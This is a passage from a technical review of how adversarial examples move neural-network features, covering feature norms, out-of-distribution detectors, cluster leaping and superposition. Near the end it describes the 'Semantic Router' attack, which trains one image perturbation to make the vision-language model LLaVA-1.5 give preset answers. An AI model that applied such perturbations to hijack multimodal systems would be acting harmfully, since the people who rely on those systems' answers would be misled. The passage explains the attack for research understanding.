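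The biases don't depend on the input, so they account for more of the output as the signal shrinks. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the constant guess. They saw the same pattern in an ImageNet network tested on sketches and other artistic renditions, and in networks with and without normalisation layers. They also proved a version of the result for idealised ReLU networks. When these networks are very deep and wide, training makes their weight matrices nearly rank one, so each responds to almost a single direction. Features that miss this direction at any layer produce a very small final output.

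So the region near the origin represents the network's default answer, which depends on the training loss. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer. Naming the correct class earned +1, naming a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, a constant prediction that ignores the image would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any class, so abstaining has the highest predicted reward. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it names a class even when almost no signal from the image remains.

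### Shorter vectors without labels

Norm is also linked to familiarity in networks that learn without class labels. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) studied SimCLR and SimSiam in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. Both methods train a network to give similar feature vectors, or embeddings, to differently cropped or recoloured copies of the same image. They measure similarity by the cosine, so an embedding's length does not directly affect the loss.

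In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the embedding norms were slightly smaller for CIFAR-10 test images than for training images, and much smaller for images from CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 other classes. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 images had the smaller norms. This reversal rules out the possibility that one dataset simply contains images that produce small norms in any network.

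Draganov and colleagues attribute the pattern to how training changes the embeddings. Each step on a cosine loss slightly lengthens the embedding, as also happens to other vectors that a network normalises. If an embedding of length 1 takes ten steps of length 0.1, each at right angles to it, its length becomes 1.05. After 100 such steps, it is 1.41. Images that resemble many others are affected by more of these steps, so their embeddings should grow more. In a simulation with classes of unequal size, the common classes ended up with longer embeddings than the rare ones.

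Real networks follow this rule less strictly, because all images share the same weights and their embeddings can't grow independently. Still, the norm correlated with other signs of familiarity. A simple classifier that compared each image with its nearest neighbours was more accurate for images with long embeddings. The roughly 50 people who labelled each CIFAR-10 test image also agreed more often when its embedding was long.

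Here a short vector means that the training data contained little like the image, not necessarily that the image has little content. A clear photograph from a rare class could also have a short embedding. The explanation applies only to losses based on the cosine, because in an ordinary classifier the feature norm affects the loss directly.

### The norm as a detector

If unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors, the norm can help detect them. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection*, Park and Teoh (2023) found that training makes hidden-layer features longer for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The gap appears even when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the features overall.

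Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, built a detector that needs only the feature norm at one block of layers. To choose the block without any unfamiliar data, they cut each training image into nine pieces and shuffled the pieces, which keeps most of the local texture but destroys the object. They picked the block where the ratio of the original images' norms to the shuffled images' norms was largest.

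The next table compares the norm with softmax confidence for detecting unfamiliar images. It gives the share of unfamiliar images that a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 wrongly accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Accepted using the norm | Accepted using confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped scenes (LSUN) | 0.07% | 32.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 7.1% | 52.1% |
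| Textures | 31.2% | 59.5% |
| Places (Places365) | 62.5% | 60.7% |

The norm worked best on visually simple images. Yu and colleagues found that complex images, whatever they show, strongly activate the early blocks, which respond to edges. The norm therefore partly measures visual complexity, and the detector had no advantage on Places365, whose images are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10.

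The last block was the best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images in only two of the six networks. In ResNet18, unfamiliar images often produced large norms in the last block, which made them hard to distinguish from familiar ones. That block feeds the penultimate feature vector, so in this network the link between norm and familiarity was weak close to the decision boundary.

Changing how a network is trained can strengthen the link between feature norm and uncertainty. Haas (2023), in *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization*, scaled all feature vectors to length 1 during training and removed the scaling afterwards. The norm was then a good indicator of the network's uncertainty, but it was much less effective in networks trained without the scaling.

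Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, present the strongest evidence against a general rule. They examined 44 ImageNet networks and concluded that unfamiliar images don't generally have smaller norms. They attribute the earlier finding mostly to simple networks with very long training. In some of the 44 networks, norms varied so widely between and within classes that an ordinary image of one class could have a smaller norm than an image of an unfamiliar object.

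These differences made a popular detector less accurate. The detector measures the distance from a feature vector to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. In the affected networks, it tended to accept any image with a short feature vector as familiar. Scaling all vectors to length 1, which leaves only their direction, reduced the average share of wrongly accepted images from 42.5% to 34.9%.

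One kind of failure did support the original idea. The unscaled detector often accepted black or single-colour images, and Müller and Hein traced this to the weak activations and short vectors that such nearly empty images produce. However, a short vector doesn't establish that an image is empty.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, treat the direction of a feature vector as its semantic content and its length as the network's confidence. They trained a second network to estimate how common each feature vector is. Unless the vectors were scaled to length 1, a clear photograph of a cat could look out-of-distribution merely because its vector was unusually long. After scaling, the vectors that pointed in common directions tended to be ones that had originally been long, so length and commonness often go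 together but are separate quantities.

### Image quality and training choices

Image quality can also change the norm, and engineers in biometrics use the norm as a quality score. *AFID* (2026), a system for identifying people from the marks their fingers leave on surfaces, uses one training loss to push the embeddings of recognisable prints away from the origin and another to pull the embeddings of background and other content-free images towards it. A short vector indicates little usable content in this system, but only because of these losses.

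A feature's norm is a limited guide to an image's quality or usefulness. In face recognition, *FunFace* (2026) finds that the norm correlates with visual quality, but images with large norms vary widely in how useful they are for recognising a person. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2025) reports that the norm of CLIP's image vectors varies considerably with what an image shows, even among images of similar quality.

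Damaging an image can also lengthen its feature vector. Kang and colleagues tested a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces shortened the feature vectors in one layer, while impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, lengthened them. The network also predicted higher ages for the noisier faces. They suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. If so, the noise gave the network more evidence of age, even though it destroyed detail that a human viewer would use.

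### Meaningless to a person

An image can be changed until it means nothing to people while a network still assigns it the same class. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 photographs that four ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They ran an attack in reverse, changing the pixels to lower the loss for the correct class, until the change was very large and the photographs looked like noise.

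With the basic version of the method, each of the four networks used to create noise images still assigned the original class to most of the images created with it, from 63.9% to 90.7% (80.6% for Inception v3). Other networks did so for at most 3.8% of the images. Any evidence of the original class in these images is therefore specific to the network used to create them.

Nie and colleagues reported the predicted classes but not the confidence or the feature norms. Their method lowers the loss, which raises the probability of the original class. When the correct class has the highest score, a small step that lowers the loss also lengthens the feature vector, according to the gradient formula for the feature norm. Many of these noise images therefore probably have long feature vectors, though nobody has checked this. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had already shown in 2015 that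 networks can be highly confident about images that people can't recognise.

This is consistent with the experiment with random patterns, even though the most confidently classified images there resembled digits. Pearce and colleagues sampled 2²⁷ of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns of 9 × 9 binary pixels, or about one in 18 quadrillion. Random sampling is very unlikely to find rare patterns that an optimiser can reach by following gradients.

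Human judgement and feature norm can therefore disagree in both directions:

| Input | What a person sees | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a learned class | A familiar object | Usually long, but varies by class |
| Clear photograph of an unlearned class | A familiar object | Often shorter |
| Black image | Nothing | Short in several networks |
| Noise optimised for one network | Noise | Probably long, but not measured |

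An ordinary adversarial example looks like its original to a person throughout the attack, so we have to examine the network's features rather than the image to tell whether they pass through a low-semantic region.

### Do adversarial examples enter such regions?

The most direct measurement suggests that adversarial examples don't end up in the low-norm regions. Kang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The attacked digits were more unusual than the clean ones by Kang and colleagues' measure, yet the predictions moved away from the constant guess. The attacked digits' features also had larger norms than those of clean digits in every layer they examined. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the features with the network's weights, so the signal grows from layer to layer instead of fading.

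This result covers only the finished examples from one attack on one small network. A vector could shorten at the boundary and lengthen again afterwards, as the calculation for a straight path predicts. The older PCA measurements also conflict with this result, because they placed most adversarial features near the centre of the distribution. Differences in how far the attacks went past the boundary might explain the disagreement.

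*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that attacks erase an image's features. It breaks a ResNet18's activations into many learned components, only a few of which are active for any image. In the last group of layers, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many components as clean images. The number of active components doesn't determine the feature vector's length, but the increase suggests an unusual mixture of features rather than an absence of them. It doesn't show whether that mixture contains real evidence for the target class.

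Even a measured drop in the norm would not show that the features had lost their content. In the two-class example, (2, 2) and (0.2, 0.2) both lie on the boundary and give each class a probability of 0.5, but the first carries substantial evidence for both classes and the second carries little for either. An image halfway between cat and dog is ambiguous, and its feature vector may be shorter than a typical cat's, but the vector can still carry substantial semantic content.

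With more classes, the cosine helps separate these cases. Under perfect neural collapse with ten classes, the midpoint between two centred class means has a cosine of 0.67 with each and −0.17 with each of the other eight. A random direction in 512 dimensions would have a cosine close to zero with every class mean. A short vector therefore indicates a conflict between classes if it has two high cosines, and missing evidence if it has none.

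### The noise region in CLIP

The shift in CLIP's vectors that Krakover and colleagues measured is not arbitrary, because attacked images gather in a common part of CLIP's feature space. They first built a simple detector that measures how close an image is to the expected end point of this shift, and tested it on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
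| One-step attack (FGSM) | 93.9% |
| PGD | 89.2% |
| DeepFool | 66.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 66.3% |

They then described the region in words. Their final detector compares an image's CLIP vector with those of ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the ten cosine similarities into one score. It needs 200 clean images for calibration but no attacked ones. For attacks on a wide ResNet, its AUROC was 99.6% on the one-step attack and 78.0% on Carlini–Wagner. The wording of the phrases mattered a great deal. "A noisy image" barely separated attacked images from clean ones, so describing the region as just noise would be too simple.

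Krakover and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the shape of the perturbations. One-step and PGD perturbations resemble random noise, while those from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner follow the edges of objects in the image. Size may also matter, because the one-step and PGD attacks had a budget of 8/255, whereas the other two search for the smallest perturbation that works. Either way, the shift depends on how CLIP encodes the perturbation, and an attack can move an image across a classifier's boundary while shifting it only slightly in CLIP's space.

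This doesn't show that the features pass through a low-norm region inside the attacked classifier. CLIP was used only to observe attacks on other networks, and a perturbation can move CLIP's features differently from the classifier's. The text-based detector also uses cosines, which ignore length, and noise seems to make CLIP's vectors longer, not shorter. And because CLIP learned from captions, a region described by phrases about image defects may be meaningful in its feature space, even if a classifier of animals and vehicles has no class for it.

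A direct test would need to measure the attacked classifier's own features. A researcher would record the penultimate-layer vector along both the attack and ray trajectories and locate the boundary crossing. At each point, they would measure the vector's norm and its cosine with every class mean, first relative to the origin and then relative to the global mean. Because norms vary between classes, they would compare each norm with that of the same image before the attack. Random noise of equal size would again serve as the baseline.

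The test also needs examples of vectors with little class content, such as those of blank images and images cut into shuffled pieces. Averages of clean feature vectors from the two classes would provide another control, because averaging alone shortens vectors that point in different directions. If the attacked vector matched these averages where it crossed the decision boundary, the image would be ambiguous between the two classes. If it were shorter than the averages, had lower cosines with both classes and no high cosine with a third, and lay closer to the vectors of blank or shuffled images, that would be good evidence that the attack passed through a low-semantic region.

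## Where does an adversarial example end up after crossing?

Researchers have given two answers. One is that the features of an attacked image join the cluster of the wrong class, so an attacked cat image has much the same features as an ordinary dog image. The other is that they land in a region with no real content of the wrong class, and the network outputs that class only because it has to output one. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because most evidence for the wrong cluster comes from the penultimate layer, while most evidence against it comes from earlier layers or from the whole network at once.

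### A leap between clusters

Su and colleagues tested where the features of attacked images land in networks whose feature clusters are easy to identify. They trained a ResNet18 and a VGG11 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long enough for neural collapse to set in, and attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

Attacked images of the same true class no longer shared a cluster, and the class averages no longer formed a simplex or any other recognisable pattern. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value barely disturbed the simplex. Such noise is typically as long as the largest perturbation the attack could make, so the perturbation's length doesn't explain the difference.

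When Su and colleagues instead grouped the same images by the class the network predicted, the average attacked feature vector for each class pointed within roughly 0.2 radians (11°) of that class's clean mean. By comparison, two clean class means are 1.68 radians (96°) apart. They call this pattern "cluster leaping".

An untargeted attack only raises the loss for the true class, so it could have moved the features to a region that fits no class well. It probably didn't because the gradient gives the most weight to the most probable wrong class. Once one wrong class becomes more probable than the others, further steps push the features mainly towards it.

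The attacked features did not reproduce the clean clusters exactly. Their averages had unequal lengths, and individual images scattered more widely. We would expect unequal lengths if attacks travel along the line between two class means and stop at different points. In a ten-class simplex whose centred means have length 1, an attack that covers 80% of that line ends with a vector of length 0.80, pointing 14° away from the wrong class's mean. An attack that overshoots the mean by 20% ends with a vector about 50% longer, at 1.24, but its direction is still only 9° from the mean's.

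Su and colleagues found the same leap on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the clean pattern broke down gradually as they raised the attack budget from 2/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training largely prevents the leap on training images, which stay near their own class's mean even under attack.

An angle of 0.2 radians corresponds to a cosine of 0.98, so the average end point, judged by its direction, is not in a low-semantic region.

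### What an average can hide

These angles describe averages, and an average can point toward a class mean even when the individual feature vectors do not. Suppose each attacked feature vector is the wrong class's mean plus half of the original class's mean. In the ten-class simplex, every such vector points 28° away from the wrong class's mean. But the ten centred means add up to zero, so if the images come equally from the other nine classes, the original-class contributions add up to a vector that points directly away from the wrong class's mean. This shortens the average slightly without changing its direction, so the direction of the average does not reveal those contributions.

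A targeted attack can expose such leftovers. Su and colleagues altered images of each class so that the network would assign them to the next class on the list, and images of the last class so that it would assign them to the first. All the images that arrived in a class came from a single other class, so any leftover they shared would have changed the direction of their average. Every attack succeeded, and the averages still lined up closely with the weight vectors of the target classes. On average, little of the original class's mean remained in the penultimate layer. The targeted attack also gave every class the same number of images, whereas the untargeted one had sent many more images to some classes than to others.

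Random scatter is harder to rule out because averaging can hide it. If each vector had a random sideways part as long as its part along the class mean, it would point 45° away from that mean. The average of 5,000 such vectors, the number of training images per CIFAR-10 class, would be less than 1° off. The spread that Su and colleagues measured within each class shrank towards zero for clean images but not for attacked ones. An individual adversarial example may therefore lie on the wrong class's side of feature space, roughly in the direction of that class's mean, without being a typical member of the class.

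### Traces of the original image

The case against a full leap began when Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) studied the connections that an image activates throughout a network, in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*. They treated the network as a graph in which the nodes are units and each connection's strength is the size of its weight times the activation that passes through it. They added connections from strongest to weakest and recorded which groups of units joined up and how long each group lasted before it merged with another. This technique, persistent homology, gives every image a set of characteristic subgraphs.

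Gebhart and colleagues compared the subgraphs of connections that adversarial and clean images activate in small networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. Depending on the network, between 80% and 100% of the adversarial examples had more connections in their subgraphs than the clean originals did, but the extra connections matched no particular class. If an attack creates evidence for the wrong class, the connections it adds should resemble those that clean images of that class activate.

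The original class was usually still recognisable from an adversarial example's subgraph. Gebhart and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the subgraphs of clean images of digits and clothing, then tested it on 2,000 adversarial examples that the network had misclassified. It predicted the true class for 70% to 83% of them, compared with 80% to 89% for clean images.

However, this result is weak evidence about the penultimate layer. In the digit and clothing networks, the two fully connected layers have about 374,000 connections, and the convolutional layers add more, but only 2,560 connections carry the penultimate features to the output. A complete leap in the last layer would therefore affect only a tiny part of the graph. The attacks were also either very small or of a kind that stops close to the boundary, so they may not have moved the features far into the wrong class.

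*FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek B.S. and Babu, 2019) looked for traces of the original image using feature inversion, which searches for an image that would produce a given set of features. It inverted features from one of the last blocks of Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. The image recovered from PGD features closely resembled the one recovered from the clean features, even though the network misclassified the attacked image.

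Feature inversion shows what information the features still contain, but the last layer need not use it. The inverted block also keeps a grid of activations that preserves the picture's layout. The network averages over this grid before classifying, which removes the layout.

The penultimate features themselves had moved considerably. At ε = 8/255, the cosine between clean and attacked vectors averaged between 0.40 and 0.63 for three kinds of PGD on a ResNet-152, which corresponds to angles of 66° and 51°. Yet the logits, which depend only on those vectors, still favoured the original class over most others. Ganeshan and colleagues ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by score before and after attacks at ε = 4/255:

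| Aim of the PGD attack on ResNet-152 | Average rank of the new class before the attack | Average rank of the original class after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the original class's probability | 21 | 247 |
| Raise the strongest rival above the original class | 5 | 22 |
| Raise the least likely class | 594 | 90 |

If no trace of the original class remained, we might expect it to rank near 500. When an attack moves an image to a similar class, a high rank for the original is unsurprising, because other terrier classes score highly on any picture of a terrier. The last row is more informative because the new class usually had little in common with the original, yet the original still ranked 90th on average. In this network, at least, the features hadn't moved all the way to the centre of an unrelated class.

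An image captioning system gave a similar result. On CIDEr, a score for how well captions match human ones, it scored 94.9 with clean images, 31.7 after a PGD attack on its own image network, and 2.8 with pure noise. The attacked features had lost much of their useful content but still held much more than noise did.

An attacker can remove much more of the original image's information. Ganeshan and colleagues designed an attack that ignores the class scores and instead weakens the strong activations in every layer while strengthening the weak ones. Feature inversion then recovered nothing recognisable, and the CIDEr captioning score fell to 4.1. Ordinary attacks therefore leave some of this information behind partly because their objective rewards only a change of class.

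### Two distances that disagree

Studies that measure distance over the whole network have reached opposite conclusions. Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, recorded the activations of all the internal units of a DenseNet, a convolutional network, for clean CIFAR-10 images and images attacked with JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Images attacked so that the network would classify them as a given class were closer to that class's centre than images of other classes were. This was still true when they used only the 20 to 40 units most relevant to the class, but not when they chose units at random.

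Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, found the reverse in a VGG-16. They traced how strongly each pixel contributes to each of 5,696 feature maps across 18 layers, and described an image by the share of its pixels that contribute most to each map. They compared 400 groups of three images, each with an original, its adversarial version from the one-step attack, and a clean image of the class the network predicted for the adversarial version. The adversarial version was farther from that clean image than the original was.

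The difference between the two attacks could account for this. The one-step attack changes every pixel and so disturbs many maps in the early layers, which increases the distance to almost any clean image. JSMA leaves most pixels unchanged. Granda and colleagues also measured distance to a class average, while Lyu and colleagues measured it to a single image. But both studies combined all the layers into one number, which can't show a change that occurs only in the deepest ones. Lyu and colleagues saw such a change when they plotted individual images layer by layer. The strongest pathways of an attacked image gradually moved away from those of the original and towards those of the wrong class.

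### Agreement in angle, disagreement elsewhere

An attacked image can match the wrong class in the last layer and still carry plenty of information about the original. With ten classes and 512 features, the differences between the logits depend on only nine directions in feature space. The other 503 don't affect which class has the largest logit, so an attack on the logits doesn't constrain how the features change along them.

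An individual feature vector can hold such information even though Su and colleagues measured a small angle in the full 512-dimensional space, because they measured it for a class average. Details such as colour, pose and background differ from one image to the next, so they largely cancel in an average but remain available in each vector. Feature inversion works on one image at a time and can use them.

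The same separation can cause an image's neighbours to belong to a different class from the one the network predicts. Suppose the two-class network has a third feature with a weight of zero for both classes, and clean images of class 1 lie near (3, 1, 0) and those of class 2 near (1, 3, 4). An attack moves an image of class 1 to (1.9, 2.1, 0). The network now predicts class 2, because 2.1 is greater than 1.9. But the image is 1.6 from the centre of class 1 and 4.2 from the centre of class 2, so all its neighbours would belong to its true class.

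This can't happen under perfect neural collapse, where the predicted class is always the one with the nearest mean. It can happen in networks trained for less time, and on test images, which don't collapse fully. Su and colleagues' networks were therefore unusually favourable to a clean leap.

The measurements also agree if the wrong class appears only near the end of the network. In that case, the early layers should still place an attacked image with its true class, which we can check directly.

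### Following the example through the layers

The gap between the activations of an attacked image and those of its original grows with depth. Chen, Li and colleagues measured this gap in GoogLeNet for three attacks on images from 100 ImageNet classes (*A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome*, 2018). At each layer, they divided the distance between the clean and attacked activations by the length of the clean activations, to make layers of different sizes comparable. For all three attacks, the ratio was small in the shallow layers and increased towards the output. They cite earlier work in which random noise did not produce this growth.

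This ratio measures how far the activations have moved but not where they end up, so Su and colleagues computed the mean of each class at every layer and assigned each adversarial example to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of their standard networks, this rule gave the true class for about 40% of adversarial examples, for both training and test images. In the later layers, the rate fell sharply.

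Early layers probably separate classes poorly, and the attack has hardly affected them yet. That would explain the 40% accuracy on attacked images, where chance is 10%, more simply than a defence inside the network would. Su and colleagues found that clean and attacked images cluster to the same extent in these layers. The right baseline is the same layer's accuracy on clean images, because an early layer that classifies few of them correctly has little accuracy to lose.

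Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, provide that comparison for a VGG16 trained on handwritten digits. They gave each image the class of its nearest neighbour among clean training images:

| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.5% | 69.2% | not reported |
| 7 | 98.9% | 44.5% | 18.5% |
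| 10 | 98.2% | 26.4% | 7.6% |
| 13 | 96.8% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Network's own answer | 99.5% | 19.9% | 3.9% |

Here the early layers do separate the classes, and the attack has already done some damage by layer 4. By layer 7, about halfway through the convolutional layers, PGD has moved most of the digits away from their own class. But the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, almost ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, so smaller attacks may do their damage in later layers.

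More recent measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with those of Su and colleagues. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, 2025) used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, at ε = 8/255. In a ResNet-20, classifying by the class centres at any one of the second, third and fourth blocks gave the correct label for more than 35% of the adversarial examples. When the researchers flagged suspicious images and classified them by a vote of these three layers, accuracy under attack was 44.2% for the ResNet-20 and 46.1% for a ResNet-18, compared with 4.9% for either network's normal output. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 83% and 80%, respectively.

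Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary networks have inherent robustness. But their attack targeted only the final output, and they chose the three layers by checking which did best on adversarial examples. An attacker who knew about the vote could also attack the early layers. The result is therefore stronger evidence of where the damage occurs than of how much of it a network could avoid.

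An adversarial example may also leave its true class and join the wrong one at different depths in the network. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of individual layers in a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. Under attacks of size 8/255 on the final output, the probes gave the target class a higher probability only in the very last layers. A car attacked to look like a tortoise to the network does not acquire tortoise features in the intermediate layers.

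Conversely, attacks aimed at the middle layers fooled mainly those layers and left the early and late ones largely unaffected. Since the early and late layers process the same attacked image, the errors it causes don't simply accumulate from one layer to the next.

If an attacked image leaves its own class in the middle of a network and reaches the wrong one only at the end, it may resemble neither class in the layers between. This would be a low-semantic stretch across layers rather than along the path of the attack. It is only a possibility, because the evidence for these two steps comes from different networks and very different attack budgets. A researcher could test it by tracking an image's similarity to both classes at every layer of one network.

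### How the end point depends on the attack

In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) tracked how close adversarial examples were to their true and predicted classes through two small digit networks and a larger CIFAR-10 network. They treated the clean training activations of a class as its manifold, the region of activation space that the class occupies. For each adversarial example, they recorded what share of its nearest neighbours belonged to the true class, counting only training images from the true and predicted classes.

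Most neighbours in the first layers belonged to the true class. After that, the result depended on the attack:

| Attack | What it keeps small | Neighbours near the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Largest change to any pixel | Mostly the wrong class |
| Pixel-by-pixel attack | Number of changed pixels | Slightly more from the wrong class |
| Carlini–Wagner | Euclidean length | Often more from the true class |
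| Elastic-net attack (EAD) | Sum of all pixel changes | Often more from the true class |

So the network could misclassify an image whose neighbours in the last hidden layer still belonged mainly to its true class, as in the example with a third feature. PGD examples came closest to moving fully into the wrong class's region. In the CIFAR-10 network and one of the digit networks, almost all their neighbours came from the wrong class after several layers. In the other digit network, this change appeared only at the end.

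Where an adversarial example ends up probably depends more on how long the attack continues after crossing the boundary than on how much it changes the image. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.46, compared with 0.21 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. But the pixel-by-pixel attack had the longest perturbations, at 2.19, and its examples ended up near the border between the two classes, so perturbation size can't be the whole explanation. That attack stops as soon as the network makes a mistake, whereas PGD continues.

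Counting neighbours doesn't measure distance, so Pócoš and colleagues added a second measure. They approximated each attacked activation by a weighted mixture of nearby training activations, then mixed the corresponding training images with the same weights. This gave them an image for each layer, and they could measure its distance to each class in pixel space. PGD again had the greatest effect. In the fully connected digit network, the move towards the wrong class was gradual, while in the two convolutional networks it happened mostly in the last few hidden layers.

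They also tested whether adversarial examples leave the region of ordinary images. For comparison, they created "rubbish" inputs, noise patterns that a network assigns to a class with at least 95% confidence. In two-dimensional plots, the rubbish inputs were well separated from the test images at every layer, although they gradually formed ten groups, one for each class. Adversarial examples were mixed in with the test images at most layers, and PGD examples stood out most near the output.

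Such plots can distort distances, so Pócoš and colleagues checked the digit networks with a score computed from the full activations. They confirmed that adversarial examples mix with test images, while rubbish inputs mostly do not. This is evidence against the idea that a typical adversarial example lands in a region empty of real images. The networks also gave confident answers to rubbish inputs whose activations lay well outside the region of the test images, so a confident answer doesn't require features like those of real images.

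### Transformers and models that answer in words

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and much of it from small ones. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information among them, show a similar late divergence. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) compares clean and attacked activations layer by layer. The attack affected only a few units in layers 0 to 2, but the activations diverged strongly in layers 9 to 11.

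Within a layer, the divergence was greatest in the outputs of the attention step, where patches exchange information. The residual connections, which add a layer's input to the result of its computation, stayed more similar to their clean versions, even late in the network. They may preserve part of the original image, much as convolutional networks did in the inversion results.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* also reports the share of the most important units that matter only for the attacked image. Among the top 2%, this share peaked at 60% to 70% in the late layers, then dropped sharply in the final one. The reason for the drop is unclear. None of these figures show whether the features had reached the wrong class's cluster, because the paper compared them with features from the clean version of the same image,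 not with class means.

Models that answer questions about images in words show a different kind of end point. In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also accepts images. They trained a single perturbation to work on many images and produce a different preset answer for each of five ImageNet classes. They then plotted the model's penultimate-layer features with PCA.

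All the attacked images gathered in one region of feature space, far from the clean ones. The feature vector of a black image with the perturbation added lay at the centre of this region, so the perturbation determined its position. But within the region, the images formed a separate subcluster for each original class.

Li and colleagues explain this by treating the perturbation δ as the starting point and the image x as a small addition to it:

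φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(δ) + J x

Here J is the Jacobian at δ. The first term is the same for every image and moves all of them to the new region. The second term depends on the image and spreads the classes apart. This reverses the usual description, in which the image determines the position and the perturbation shifts it.

The formula is only a rough guide at realistic sizes. Li and colleagues scaled an image up from zero and compared the model's actual features with the formula's prediction. For LLaVA, the error grew from 5% of the features' length at a scale of 0.1 to 91% at a scale of 50. The clustering doesn't depend on the approximation. It also appeared in two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and with two to nine classes. Within a subcluster, the average cosine between attacked images was at least 0.95 after PCA.

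These features fit neither of the original answers well. They are far from the features of clean images, yet they carry clear information about what each image shows. That information survives partly because this attack, unlike an ordinary one, had to give each class its own output, which was possible only if the model could still tell the classes apart.

The perturbation could also set pixels to any value within a frame around the picture or a patch in one corner, so φ(δ) may not dominate when the changes are faint. The plots compared attacked images only with clean images of the five original classes, not with clean images that lead to the preset answers. The attacked features might lie close to the features of those missing images, or in a region that no natural image reaches.

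## Why can so small a change in the input move the features so far?

One reason is that small changes to many inputs can add up. Suppose a unit reads all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's output by 0.96. Shifts of the same size with random signs typically change it by only 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples this way in 2014, and the arithmetic holds for any unit that adds up many inputs.

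Researchers disagree about why trained networks react so strongly to changes in directions that people barely notice. Some think networks squeeze too many features into too few dimensions, and others think networks ignore most of the differences between classes. A third group thinks the sensitive directions carry real but fragile information, and a fourth thinks decision boundaries lie needlessly close to the images. These explanations lead to different expectations about how attacked features move.

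### Features that overlap

In work on superposition, a feature is a property of the input, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature also changes the measured values of others. This interference usually does little harm, because an ordinary image activates only a few features at once.

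The smallest example has three features in a plane, with unit vectors 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The inner product of any two is −½. If an input contains the features in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, the layer's activations are h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃, and the reading of feature 1 is

v₁ · h = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

If the three features had separate dimensions, an attacker could lower this reading only by reducing x₁. Here the attacker can also raise x₂ and x₃, so if each amount may change by at most 0.1, the reading can fall by 0.2 instead of 0.1. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the reading can fall √1.5, or about 1.22, times as far as it could with separate dimensions. For k unit vectors spread evenly over m dimensions, this factor is √(k/m), so a layer with 512 dimensions would need 51,200 features for the factor to reach 10.

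Overlap changes the predicted class only in some cases. If the three features are classes, the gap between the first two logits is 1.5(x₁ − x₂). The third amount cancels, so the network always predicts the class with the most evidence. With four classes in the plane, that is no longer guaranteed. Suppose v₃ points opposite v₁ and v₄ opposite v₂, with the two pairs at right angles, so that z₁ = x₁ − x₃ and z₂ = x₂ − x₄. An input with amounts (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0) belongs to class 1. Raising x₃ to 0.15 lowers z₁ to 0.35, and the network now predicts class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. The activations move from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.35, 0.4), which shortens the vector from 0.64 to 0.53.

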